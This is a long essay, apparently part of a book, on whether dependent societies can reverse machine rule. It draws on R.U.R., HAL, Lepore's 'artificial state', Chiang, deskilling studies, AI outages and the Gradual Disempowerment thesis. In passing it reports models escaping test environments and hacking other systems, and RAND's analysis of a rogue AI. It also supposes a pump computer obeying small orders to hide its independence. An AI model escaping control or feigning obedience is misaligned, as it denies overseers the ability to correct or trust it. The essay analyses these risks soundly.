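These stories draw on the old idea that a master comes to depend on his servant. The most famous version is in the *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807) by the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel. As Saunders (2025) explains it in *What's Wrong with the Master?*, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Two people each want the other to recognise them as free, and they fight to the death over it.
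2. If one dies, the winner has gained nothing, because a corpse can't recognise anybody.
3. So one of them gives in out of fear, and they become master and servant.
4. The master now gets recognition, but from someone he looks down on, so it is worth little to him.
5. The servant does all the work, so the master depends on him for the things he uses, and even for being a master.

The master wanted to be completely independent and to have the respect of an equal, but he has neither. The servant develops an independence of his own by working on things and shaping them.

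Saunders has doubts about how much this proves. Someone who kicks Saunders's bike whenever they walk past it "depends" on him to own a bike, but that dependence is hardly worth worrying about. Relying on another person's labour is more serious, though a master might be able to do the work and prefer not to. Saunders also cites Frantz Fanon, who wrote about colonialism and observed that the master he had in mind wanted work from the slave, not recognition. Masters who do want recognition can get it from each other. Saunders concludes that being a master is wrong because it means dominating people, whether or not the master suffers for it.

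In *The Tragedy of the Master* (2015), the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh applied Hegel's idea to automation. He argued that the main problem is that people remain masters, not that machines will enslave them, as people have long feared. Masters become vulnerable because they depend on the technology, and alienated because it does the work that once connected them with nature. They also become automated themselves. Coeckelbergh considered the objection that somebody still has to keep the machines going. He thought supervising a machine isn't work in the relevant sense, but repairing it is, because it takes practical know-how. By that standard, the old engineers in the country below sea level, who could mend a pump, were less dependent than an official who watches the computer's dials.

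Coeckelbergh then questioned his own argument, including whether people and machines should be described as masters and slaves at all. He still thought the comparison usefully drew attention to relations between people, such as who holds power and who loses their job.

Kanta Dihal, who studies stories about AI, takes the comparison with slavery more literally in *Enslaved Minds* (2020). Dihal points out that people in the past achieved a life of ease by making an exploited underclass do the work. Giving a machine a mind raises a much greater moral problem than giving it muscles. If human slaves were right to rebel, intelligent machines might be right to rebel too. The trial in "The Second Renaissance" lends itself to this reading because a lawyer quotes the *Dred Scott* decision of 1857, in which the US Supreme Court ruled that Black Americans could not be citizens.

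Coeckelbergh's worry applies to a dishwasher as much as to a robot with a mind, because people can become helpless without either. Dihal's worry applies only if the machine is someone who can be wronged, so a story can support one worry without supporting the other.

### *R.U.R.* as a test

One of Dihal's examples, Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, has material for both arguments. In the 1923 English version, Helena Glory comes to the robot factory on behalf of the Humanity League, which wants to free the robots. Domin, the general manager, introduces his typist, Sulla. When Helena refuses to believe that Sulla is a robot, Domin offers to have Sulla cut open, and Sulla doesn't mind. Helena then meets the human managers, takes them for robots, and asks how they can put up with such treatment.

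The managers say robots want nothing, and at this point they may be right. Occasionally a robot throws down whatever it is holding and gnashes its teeth. The staff call this Robot's Cramp and send the robot to the stamping mill to be crushed. Helena thinks the cramp is a sign of a soul. Dr Gall, the head of research, is working on nerves that will let robots feel pain, so they stop breaking their fingers in machines.

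Ten years later, Helena has married Domin and persuaded Gall to make some of the robots more like people. One of these, Radius, refuses to work and tells her, "You only give orders. You do nothing but talk." His complaint is very close to Hegel's view of the master. Humans have almost stopped having children, and governments have bought robots by the thousand as soldiers. The universities want to limit production, but the shareholders refuse. When Helena asks whether anyone has demanded that production stop altogether, Gall says that nobody has the courage, because robots are so convenient that people would stone him to death.

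Helena attempts the reversal alone by burning the only copy of the formula for making robots. According to Seton Hill University's *RUR*, an online guide to the play, she thinks ending production will stop the economic and political collapse. But the robots have already revolted, and the formula was the only thing the managers could have bargained with. Domin had planned to escape with it by sea and dictate terms, since the robots can't reproduce without it.

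Domin is the kind of master Fanon described. He wants "an aristocracy nourished by millions of mechanical slaves" and doesn't care what the slaves think of him. He and his colleagues get all the admiration they need from each other and from Helena, so Hegel's argument about recognition doesn't apply to them. His argument about work does, because humanity has handed over its labour and its armies to the robots.

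The argument about recognition fits Radius better. In *The Phenomenology of Robots*, Kinyon (1999) argues that Radius wants above all to be lord over humans, and that he defeats himself by having them killed, because nobody is left to acknowledge him. The robots spare only Alquist, a builder who still works with his hands. They soon find that they can't make any more robots and beg him to rediscover the formula, so they depend on the last of their former masters, who can't help them. In the Czech original, their leader Damon lets Alquist dissect him in the search for the formula, but Kinyon notes that the 1923 translation cut Damon out completely.

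Radius is hard to see as the hero of a justified revolt. When Helena offers him equality, he answers, in Kinyon's translation, "I want to be the lord of others." Kinyon compares him to the communist leaders whom Čapek accused of wanting power rather than to help. The robots' manifesto orders them to kill every man and woman on Earth and then go back to work, which makes their revolt hard to see as a fight by slaves for freedom.

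While the robots surround the house, the people inside argue about whose fault it is. One of the managers blames the robots. Alquist blames everyone who pursued profit and progress, himself included. Gall blames himself because he changed the robots, and Helena says he did it for her. Alquist is probably right about how people came to depend on robots. But if anyone wronged the robots, Gall and Helena bear much of the blame, though they care more about the robots than anyone else in the play. They gave some of the robots the ability to resent slavery and did not free them, which made those robots victims and then enemies. If the managers were right about Sulla in the first act, nobody could have wronged her in that way.

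### Whether the stories cheat

A sceptic can say that these stories win sympathy for machines by making them human. The audience sees a person suffering, and the writer calls the person a robot. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson published a chapter called "Robots should be slaves". When she later answered a question about Čapek's robots, she headed her answer *clones should not be slaves* (Bryson 2015), separating manufactured people from machines.

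The objection largely succeeds against *R.U.R.* As The New Atlantis' *Machine Morality and Human Responsibility* (2011) points out, Čapek's robots are biological and look human. Gall's robots sweat with fear. The play gives excellent reasons not to enslave people grown in vats, but those reasons don't extend to machines like tractors. Čapek saw the problem himself, though, and treated it as comedy. Helena pities Sulla because of her face, then mistakenly pities the human managers because someone told her that the officials were robots.

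HAL is harder to dismiss. It has no body, only a glowing lens and the soft voice of the actor Douglas Rain. The pity viewers feel during the shutdown depends on that voice, on HAL saying that it is afraid, and on the song. Without them, viewers would just see Bowman removing circuit boards, but the case against the mission's planners would be equally strong. A machine given two conflicting orders will fail at one of them whether or not it has feelings, and the people who gave the orders are responsible.

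"The Second Renaissance" relies most heavily on sympathy for the machines. In one scene, men beat a robot that looks like a young woman and tear off her skin while she cries that she is real. The same attack on a vending machine would be vandalism. The second half of the film relies on sympathy much less, because bombing Zero One would be just as foolish if its machines had no inner life, as long as they would otherwise have kept the peace.

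At first, the geth are the best answer to the sceptic. They have a single light where a face would be, many programs share one body, and Legion calls itself "we". But BioWare didn't trust players to keep sympathising with such characters. In the third game, Legion gives the geth an upgrade that makes them individuals, and says "I" shortly before it dies. Kinyon found the same device in the Czech text of *R.U.R.* Czech speakers can usually leave out the word for "I", and Radius first uses it when he says he wants to be lord of humans.

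A good reply to the sceptic is that a humanlike robot isn't a cheat if the story is also about people. According to *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024), stories about AI are often also about slavery, racism and labour, and Dihal thinks that robot uprisings offer a new way to consider how people have enslaved each other. But we learn less about what people owe to machines from a story that is really about human slaves. If *R.U.R.* is about workers, its plainest betrayal is that when workmen in America revolted against the robots and smashed them, other people gave the robots guns to use against the workmen, which Helena mentions only in passing.

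## The view that the stories are about human rulers

On one reading of stories like *R.U.R.*, the real rulers are the people who own, program or profit from the ruling machine. The machine stands for these people, so a revolt against it is a revolt against them. In *R.U.R.*, shareholders insist that the factory keep making robots, and governments buy the robots as soldiers.

The historian Jill Lepore makes the fullest recent case for this reading in *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State*, published in August 2026. *Silicon Valley reads a lot of science fiction*, a Scientific American interview with her, begins with how the robots in the robot-apocalypse plot got so much power and who gave it to them, a part of the story that usually gets skipped.

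### The artificial state

In the interview, Lepore defines the artificial state as both a fantasy of a world beyond humans and something companies are already building. Unlike citizens of a democracy, nobody in the artificial state consents to being governed, because the rulers are machines that belong to corporations, which belong to "people who we did not elect."

Harvard FAS's *Jill Lepore on history, dangers of 'the artificial state'* defines the artificial state more narrowly, as the digital communication infrastructure through which governments and companies automate public debate and ultimately control it. A company that decides which political posts people see can influence an election, but the winners still govern. Only the definition in the interview describes a ruling machine, but many of Lepore's present-day examples, such as voters who ask chatbots how to vote, fit the narrower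 definition better.

Lepore doesn't object to government computers as such. American officials have used tabulating machines to count the census since the late nineteenth century, and she thinks such machines help a modern country to function. As Kavenna notes in *The Ghost in the Machine*, a review of the book, Lepore lists some artificial things she admires, including pianos and foetal heart monitors. She thinks the trouble began around the start of this century, when Silicon Valley's libertarians decided that laws did not apply to the internet, and that a few companies whose leaders see themselves as above the nation-state then took over.

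Szalai (2026), in *Rule by automation*, her review for *The New York Times*, explains that in Lepore's account the grant of power grew out of a "perfectly sensible" wish to make government run more smoothly. Lepore also blames citizens who post about politics and then don't bother to vote. Yu Bingxia (2026), in *人造国家*, a Chinese review whose title means "The Artificial State", sees in all this the very old wish of a few people to control everyone else, with the help of ordinary people who hope to earn a little by serving them.

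Lepore traces the fantasy through science fiction back to the 1860s, the decade of Butler's letter about machines. She thinks that a handful of billionaires, including Sam Altman, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, direct the artificial state, so she needs stories in which somebody is in charge. That makes her favourite example, Forster's "The Machine Stops", an awkward choice. Nobody owns Forster's Machine or gets rich from it, and his people, like Butler's mill owners, lose control to a process that nobody directs.

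### Whether the billionaires misread the stories

Lepore says these men read a lot of science fiction and read it badly, taking warnings as "a set of assembly instructions." Her main example is Musk's love of Douglas Adams's comic novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* (1979). In it, a firm builds luxury planets for the very rich, and the Earth turns out to be a computer that someone else commissioned. Lepore thinks Musk missed the novel's attack on empire and wealth. Musk has said he learned from it that finding the right question is harder than finding the answer. That idea is also in the novel, so he may have read it selectively rather than badly.

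Lepore also complains that technology leaders prefer "libertarian people from the 1950s" such as Robert Heinlein and Isaac Asimov to Octavia Butler or Ursula Le Guin. Heinlein fits the description, but in Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" four computers plan the whole world economy, which is not a libertarian arrangement. Lepore seems to have misread that story as a case for free enterprise.

Szalai doubts that close reading would save anybody, and suggests that Musk may not care what Adams meant. That seems more likely than Lepore's own explanation, and it fits her larger argument better. If the artificial state makes a few people enormously powerful, they can understand every warning and still carry on.

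Other critics object to the history. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey, in *The Times Literary Supplement*, called it selective and said that Lepore cares more about the idea of machine rule than about the institutions behind it. He thought her lessons amount to not surrendering judgement to machines, which is a poor guide to repairing a democracy. Mintz (2026), in *History Without a Master Key*, observed that none of her books offers a single cause for how America developed. He reads them as a set of questions about who controls knowledge and who makes decisions. That makes the new book hard to refute and limits what it can show about why people hand over power.

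A more basic objection is that letting something impersonal make decisions has worked rather well. An article in the New Statesman argues that people did this long ago, when they created the modern state, and that their living conditions improved enormously. Lepore would presumably answer that voters can dismiss a government. She made an earlier version of her argument in *The Artificial State* (2024), an essay for *The New Yorker*. The Engineering Ethics Blog (2024) replied that the average voter probably allows for online distortions before voting, but neither side has shown how much voters do so. The blog's reply works only against the narrower definition, because knowing that a ruler is biased is not much use to people who can't remove it.

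### Corporations as runaway machines

Lepore takes part of her argument from the science fiction writer Ted Chiang. *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017) starts with Musk's example of a strawberry-picking AI that keeps improving itself until it has covered the world in strawberry fields. The AI intends no harm, but it has one goal and never considers whether that goal makes sense.

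Chiang pointed out that corporations already behave like this. They pursue growth and market share whatever the damage. Their employees may have doubts, but the market doesn't reward acting on them. He also thought it revealing that anyone would picture a superintelligence this way, when it could just as well be a kindly genie or a mathematician proving theorems too abstract for people to follow. He concluded that Silicon Valley had imagined "a devil in their own image". When he called for the machines to wake up, he meant that corporations should notice what they were doing.

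In a 2023 essay for *The New Yorker*, he compared AI to a management consulting firm, which executives hire partly so that they can blame someone else for unpopular decisions. The comparison suggests that owners may also use a machine to deflect blame. In the country below sea level, farmers whose fields are flooded will be angry with the computer, and may never find out who told it to value the capital more highly.

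The mathematician Olle Häggström (2018) summarized Chiang as arguing that only capitalism is a real danger because superintelligent AI does not exist yet, and called this a non sequitur. Something that does not exist yet can still be a real danger. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), agreed that companies and imaginary AIs both pursue one goal relentlessly. But he saw this as part of a wider pattern, since evolution does the same with reproduction and politics with getting elected. If so, an AI could acquire this tendency without the influence of capitalists.

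The claim about Silicon Valley's self-portrait is weaker still. A fear's origin doesn't show whether it is justified, and this fear is older than Silicon Valley. Butler wrote about it on a sheep station in the 1860s, and Turing talked about machines taking control in 1951, when hardly anyone was making money from computers.

The comparison between corporations and AI holds up well in one respect, because neither has to hate anybody to do great harm. But corporations have to act through employees, who can refuse an order, leak it to a newspaper or go on strike, and a court can break up the firm. A corporation also can't make decisions much faster than its meetings allow. And its owners need somewhere to live, so the shareholders of a strawberry company would presumably want it to stop expanding before its fields replaced their homes.

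All this makes a runaway corporation easier to stop than a runaway AI. People have still had trouble controlling corporations, which is a reason to worry more about AI, so Chiang's comparison supports the fear he hoped to reduce. The gap may also be narrowing, because a company that replaces its staff with AI loses the people who might have refused orders.

### *This Perfect Day*

Chiang and Lepore have to interpret most stories to find the owners behind the machine, but Ira Levin put them in the plot of *This Perfect Day* (1970). A computer called UniComp, buried under the Alps, decides where everyone lives, what work they do, and whether they may have children. Each person wears a bracelet and touches it to a scanner before doing almost anything. Monthly injections keep people healthy, docile and fairly cheerful, and UniComp quietly has them killed at around sixty-two.

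The hero, Chip, learns to avoid the full dose and eventually escapes to an island of people who still want their freedom despite the system's treatment. He works out that UniComp deliberately tolerates such islands because they keep troublemakers out of the way. So he recruits a small team to go back with explosives and destroy UniComp.

When they get inside, one of the team pulls a gun on the others and leads them to the programmers, who live in great luxury underground and decide what UniComp does. Their leader is Wei, one of the founders of the society, who everybody believes died long ago. He has stayed alive by having surgeons attach his head to a younger body. He congratulates the rebels and invites them to join the programmers, who treat getting this far as the test for admission.

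The programmers protect UniComp by making rulers of the rebels who reach it, which is a cleverer defence than any of Colossus's explosions. Each generation produces a few people able and stubborn enough to get that far. A revolt that nearly succeeds therefore strengthens the regime, because a capable opponent becomes an official. For this to work, the rebels must hate UniComp enough to attack it but still be willing to accept a comfortable life among the programmers.

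Chip accepts and spends months earning Wei's trust, much as Bakst earned Multivac's. When the next group of rebels arrives, he takes their explosives, kills Wei and blows up UniComp.

UniComp, the computer in Ira Levin's *This Perfect Day*, has no ambitions and does what its programmers tell it. A large enough civil service could do the same job. The computer makes the decisions of a human government look like the results of calculation, so people accept them without wondering who gains. The Reverend Mother in *Dune* describes the same arrangement with the phrase "other men with machines".

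But discovering that humans control UniComp doesn't make it easy to do without. It distributes the food and the work, and people who have taken its drugs since childhood will suddenly have to cope without them. Chip could have stayed among the programmers and tried to hand over control gradually, but he would then have been an unelected ruler with good intentions, which is roughly how Wei sees himself. The novel ends soon after the explosion, so Levin didn't have to describe the hunger of the first week.

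### *The Steel Crocodile* and *The Shockwave Rider*

The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction pairs two other novels of the period in which political and technical elites use computers "with good intentions but repressively". In D. G. Compton's *The Steel Crocodile* (1970), the sociologist Matthew Oliver takes a job at a secretive institute that collects scientific research from across Europe in one computer. Its directors use the computer to find work they think would harm society, and stop it from going further.

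These rulers are harder to dismiss than Levin's because they don't rule for luxury. Some discoveries probably are too dangerous to publish, and somebody would have to decide which. The objection is that the directors decide in secret, so no one outside can tell them when they are wrong. Calvin's Machines have the same fault. The argument from good government and the objections to it therefore apply to human rulers as well as computers.

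In John Brunner's *The Shockwave Rider* (1975), everyone in America depends on a computer network that holds records of their lives. Officials and companies can read these records, but ordinary people can't. Nick Haflinger has run away from a government centre that trains gifted children, and he survives by using a stolen code to give himself one new identity after another. He releases a "tapeworm", a program that spreads through the network and makes public whatever the powerful have been hiding. Nobody can remove it without dismantling the network, which the country can't manage without.

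Dependence usually protects the ruler in these stories, but in Brunner's novel it protects the rebel. His hero also leaves the machine running and changes who can see its data, so people keep all of its services and the reversal causes them almost no hardship. Brunner ends the novel by putting two proposals to a vote, one to abolish poverty and one to stop anyone from profiting unfairly from secret knowledge, and asking readers how they voted.

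Brunner's book is optimistic. His citizens stay surprisingly calm when they learn what their leaders have done, whereas people in *Westworld* riot when Dolores sends them their files. Brunner may still have been right about the main point. If the trouble with a ruling machine is who controls it, people can try to take control of it before they consider switching it off.

### Data centres

Lepore thinks a real-life reversal may have begun, in the form of opposition to the data centres that run AI. She told Scientific American that the artificial state seemed to be rising fast when she wrote the book in the summer of 2025. During the American primaries in the spring and summer of 2026, she said, voters of all parties turned against officials who had approved data centres. She thought one could "hear the screaming of the brakes". She has also pointed to proposals such as a moratorium in New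 York.

If owners are the real rulers, opposing data centres is a sensible way to resist them, because a data centre, unlike an algorithm, needs land, electricity and a permit from officials who face elections. In a 1964 speech, which Delton quotes in *What Now, Humanist?*, the student leader Mario Savio urged protesters to stop the machine to send a message "to the people who run it, to the people who own it". A council can send that message by refusing a permit, without anyone having to physically block the machine.

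It is less clear that the voters have the same enemy in mind as Lepore. Someone may oppose a data centre because of its noise or its effect on electricity bills and still use a chatbot at home. Stopping a new data centre also doesn't take back authority that people have already given away. At best, it slows the growth of dependence. That could matter a good deal, because in the model of delayed revolt, slower growth gave people much more time than valuing freedom more highly did. But a town that refuses is in the position of Butler's mill owner, since the company can build in the next town.

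Lepore's confidence about how this will end comes partly from fiction. She said that natural limits stop the machine from growing, and that this "always happens in the stories". Forster's Machine does stop, but Williamson's humanoids get around their energy shortage, and Colossus is fully operational at the end of the film. One reviewer quoted in Book Marks' page of review extracts, *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State*, noted that she ends the book by urging people to unplug, and called this only a first step.

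### Whether the owners stay in charge

A machine able to act for itself could rule its owners too, and in many of the stories it does. This is the strongest reason to doubt that the stories are only about human rulers. The American president ends up obeying Colossus, the humanoids operate on their own inventor, and the robots in *R.U.R.* kill the factory's shareholders along with everybody else.

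Lepore takes from Chiang the idea that there is no particular reason to expect real robots to behave like ruthless corporations unless the people who run such corporations program them that way. Asimov had already supplied another reason, since his Machines get rid of their opponents for humanity's sake, not for profit. HAL's planners weren't after money either when they gave it orders it couldn't reconcile. Better owners would remove the danger of robots programmed to be ruthless, but not the dangers in these two stories.

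Finn (2026), in *The Science Fictional Politics of Governing Artificial Intelligence*, shares much of Lepore's view. He calls the artificial state "incredibly brittle" because it depends on many people continuing to believe in it. Yet he begins the essay with recent news that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had escaped their secure test environments and hacked into other companies' systems. Escaping a test environment is far from ruling anyone, but systems that can escape their owners' control don't fit easily into a theory in which the owners are in charge.

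Finn's point about brittleness shows where the two kinds of ruler differ most. Human rulers need other people to guard the building, repair the pumps and believe the official story, and they fall when enough of those people stop. An AI that could do these jobs itself would not need anyone to believe the story. So the reading explains well how the AI gets power, since people with something to gain usually arrange it, but it can't establish what happens once the machine no longer needs them.

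Suppose that a private company owns the pump computer in the country below sea level, and its directors told it to save the capital because they have property there. If the computer simply obeys, parliament can take over the company, change the instructions and keep the country dry. The directors could seriously threaten to turn off the pumps first, but the flood would reach them too. If the computer acts for itself, parliament will have taken over a company that doesn't control it. Parliament could test this beforehand by having the directors order something that the computer advises against. A refusal would show that the computer acts for itself, but obedience wouldn't settle the question, because a clever computer might obey a small order to hide its independence.

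## Whether a dependent society can switch its machines off

Even if parliament took over the pump company and the computer obeyed, parliament would still have to decide whether the country could manage without the computer. The stories differ on this. Butler's professor thought people could survive giving up steam, and Herbert's people manage without computers. Forster's people die without their Machine, and Williamson's humanoids never let anyone try to live without them.

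No real society has given its government to a machine, so none has had to take it back. But people do lose AI tools temporarily when a server fails, a regulator intervenes or a company withdraws a product, and researchers have begun to measure the effects. These vary a good deal with the kind of dependence.

### Doctors without their AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera, looking for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one, and patients of doctors with high rates are less likely to get cancer later. Several companies sell AI systems that mark suspicious spots on the screen.

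*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. The AI then came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with those from AI-free days in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Without AI, they found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before its introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards, a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

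On the days with AI, the rate was 25.3%, no higher than the same doctors had achieved before they used it. Anyone who compared only the days with and without AI would conclude that it was helping. If the result is right, the AI was partly making up for a decline it had caused, and a society could easily mistake that for a benefit.

There are good reasons to doubt the result. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, so the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the extra work might explain the fall (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). Rates also fell furthest at the centres where they had been highest, a pattern that chance alone tends to produce. The doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as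 before, so they may mostly have been missing less dangerous growths.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they gave it up. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres:

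| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Without it afterwards, they were about as good as they had been at the start, once the researchers allowed for differences between the patients.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies' results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped altogether. The loss of skill may come from a habit of relying on AI, which fades once the AI is gone. That would help anyone planning a reversal, because giving up the AI would itself restore the skill.

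*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) makes this explanation less convincing. The study analysed 4,712 patients at one centre where half of the examination rooms had AI for three years, and found no decline in adenoma detection in the examinations without it. If using AI part of the time harms a doctor's unaided work, the harm should have appeared there too. However, doctors could have improved for other reasons over three years, which would hide a small loss.

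The Norwegian result also has weaknesses. The experienced doctors gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have relied on it, and some of the less experienced ones did fewer than 30 examinations after giving it up. The trial also excluded polyps under five millimetres, which may be the ones the Polish doctors missed. This research is so new that *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review published in October 2026, four months after the Norwegian trial, counted the Polish study as the only direct evidence.

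### People who never learned

All of the Polish doctors had learned their trade long before the AI arrived. Forster's characters never learned to do without the Machine, and there is much less evidence about dependence in people who never learned the skills in the first place.

For *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten heavy chatbot users in South Korea, mostly students in their twenties, to go without chatbots for four working days and keep a diary. The participants put off some tasks and abandoned others. One stopped polishing her English emails to her professor. They were reluctant to ask other people for help because they assumed it would be a burden. One feared being seen as a "finger prince", Korean slang for someone who asks questions he could easily have looked up. A junior developer called himself "a developer who can't even catch a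 bug". One student said she would not have joined the study if a coding assignment had fallen in that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT, and that she had little wish to learn.

Her problem resembles that of Fritz Leiber's novelists, who smash their wordmills and then can't begin a story. But some of the ten also understood their work better and felt more strongly that it was theirs, which is roughly what Herbert's Reverend Mother says about losing a crutch. Ten people are too few to show how common either reaction is. They also knew they would get their chatbots back in four days, so they could postpone tasks with little harm. A permanent withdrawal might have been much worse for them, or it might have made them learn.

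A machine can also leave people more skilled. Customer-support agents who had used an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace when the assistant went down, according to earlier research cited by Wu (2026) in *AIDA*. They had apparently picked up its methods, perhaps because they still had to talk to the customers themselves. In "With Folded Hands", by contrast, Gay stops playing the violin even though she has the best teachers in the universe.

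### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023, citing privacy concerns, and lifted the ban late that month. The ban was an accidental experiment in taking an AI away from a whole country, but ChatGPT was only four months old, so few institutions can have come to depend on it.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared programmers in Italy with programmers in Austria and France, using public records from GitHub, a website where people store and share code. It reported that among Italian users who listed an employer or other organisation, releases, meaning finished versions of a program, fell by about half in the first two business days and then recovered. These users release something on only about one day in forty, so the drop was small in absolute terms. Their total activity didn't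 change significantly, and users who listed no organisation showed no effect.

The two economists have since replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which used over 36,000 programmers, added Spain to the comparison and found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of code. Experienced programmers resolved somewhat fewer reported problems. Less experienced ones were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two business days of the ban, perhaps because the ChatGPT of 2023 often gave wrong answers that beginners couldn't spot. *Beyond Code* (2025), another analysis of the ban, estimated that Italian developers' productivity immediately fell by 8.7%. The estimates therefore range from no significant overall effect to a modest loss, well short of the collapse that ends Forster's story.

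Part of the reason is that many Italians could still use AI during the ban. Other AI tools, including GitHub's coding assistant, stayed legal, and searches for VPNs, which make a user appear to be in another country, jumped. The stories mostly overlook this difficulty. Erewhon needed years of civil war to enforce its ban on machines, while Italy's authority blocked one website and could not make people want to give it up. If parliament switched off the pump computer, farmers with wet fields might well rent time on a foreign one.

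### When the AI goes down

Programmers rely on AI far more now than they did in 2023, and its failures provide newer evidence. Wu compiled a register of 5,868 outages at 30 technology providers between January 2025 and October 2026. In about one hour out of every seven, at least one of the register's 17 AI model companies had a problem that affected developers.

Wu then looked at people who write automatic trading programs for cryptocurrency exchanges, because public records show both when they release a new program and when their old ones trade. On the day of an eight-hour outage at Anthropic or OpenAI, the number of traders releasing a new program fell to 67% of its usual level. It was 82% on the second day, 66% on the third and 123% on the fourth. Over the four days, there were about 15% fewer releases than he would have expected without an outage. The rebound on the last day could be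 chance, but the initial fall probably isn't, since other kinds of program by the same traders showed no drop.

The outages barely affected programs that were already running. Trades that exploit price differences between exchanges stayed at 99% of their normal rate. The programs that make these trades have to act in a fraction of a second, and a call to an AI model takes several seconds, so their owners can't have built one into each trade.

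The stories usually don't distinguish between needing AI to build machines and needing it to run them. The traders need it only to build them. If the pump computer were like that, the pumps would keep running after it was switched off, and people would find out only later that nobody could design a new pump. Forster's Machine is the opposite case, because it needs constant repair by a part of itself.

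Cryptocurrency traders are an unusual group, and the records don't show which of them use AI. Still, releases fell even though rival AI services were usually available. Many traders seem to have waited for their usual tool instead of switching to another or writing the code themselves. Waiting is sensible when an outage lasts eight hours, but nobody knows what the same people would do if one ran into a third month.

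### Food, power and the drastic options

None of this evidence concerns material dependence, since programmers who lose a chatbot can still get food. But people in rich countries depend on computer networks for food, power and money, so removing an AI that had spread through those networks could severely disrupt all three, even if nobody needed the AI itself.

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American research organisation, examined last resorts against an AI that had escaped control and spread widely, such as shutting down the internet everywhere. He concluded that the options might well fail and that the broadest of them would do enormous damage to the systems people depend on. The officials in *Mission: Impossible* make much the same point when they warn against destroying the Entity.

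The pessimistic stories look strongest in this scenario. Because the AI could be anywhere, people use a crude method on everything at once, and that causes the damage. A machine in a known building, with known connections, would be far easier to remove. How much a society loses by switching its machines off therefore depends partly on how precisely it can do so, and engineers can plan for that precision.

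### The return of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, the model many people were used to, from ChatGPT. GPT-4o had a warm and sometimes flattering manner, and some users thought of it as a friend or partner. They protested so loudly that OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. Sam Altman said that people's attachment to particular models seemed different from and stronger than their attachment to earlier technology.

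OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day, though that could have meant hundreds of thousands of people. Some of them protested again, but this time the company went ahead.

Users' attachment to GPT-4o delayed its withdrawal by six months but didn't prevent it. That is some evidence against the stories in which love for the machine makes it permanent, but GPT-4o was easier to withdraw than a ruling AI would be. It didn't govern anyone, its users could move to a similar model on the same website, and the people who loved it didn't get to decide whether to keep it. In "With Folded Hands", Aurora liked the humanoid and could have sent it away herself. Attachment probably matters most where the attached people make the decision, as voters would.

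Research on this is thin. *AI Downtime as Digital Disruption*, a working paper about Reddit discussions of a ChatGPT outage in December 2024, describes emotional attachment and practical reliance as overlapping. But people who discuss an outage on Reddit are unlikely to be typical users. Oh and colleagues deliberately left emotional dependence out of their study.

### Gradual disempowerment

In all of these cases, somebody could still restore the tool or take it away. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four co-authors argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose that ability without any AI seizing power. They observe that large institutions serve people fairly well partly because those institutions need them. As AI takes over what people now contribute, that reason weakens in three areas at once.

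The economy needs people as workers and customers. Firms pay wages, and workers spend them, so firms make what workers want. If AI does the work more cheaply, firms that keep their staff lose out to firms that replace them. Butler's mill owner would have predicted this. Wages then make up a shrinking share of income, and firms produce more for whoever has the money, which may increasingly mean other firms and their AI systems.

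Culture has relied on people to create ideas and pass them on. This has limited how harmful a popular idea can be, because an idea that ruins its believers tends to die out with them. AI can now write songs, news and arguments, and keep people company. If machines create and choose more of the ideas, those ideas can spread without being good for humans.

A state that needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and fight its wars has to offer them something in return. Kulveit and his co-authors compare a state without that need to those that live on oil revenue and can neglect their people. If AI companies paid most of the tax and AI did the work of clerks and soldiers, elections could continue, but voters would have much less leverage over the government.

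Each change makes the others harder to resist. Rich firms lobby the state, the state writes rules that suit them, and AI-made culture may persuade people that all this is progress. Suppose that in the country below sea level, taxes on workers once supplied 80% of parliament's revenue, but after thirty years the pump company supplies 80% instead. A general strike would have emptied the treasury within weeks in the early days, but would have little effect on it thirty years later.

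In the earlier model of withdrawal, people could always revolt and only had to decide whether it was worth what they would lose. Kulveit and his co-authors describe people who need the machines more while institutions need people less, so people would lose more by revolting as their power to do so declines.

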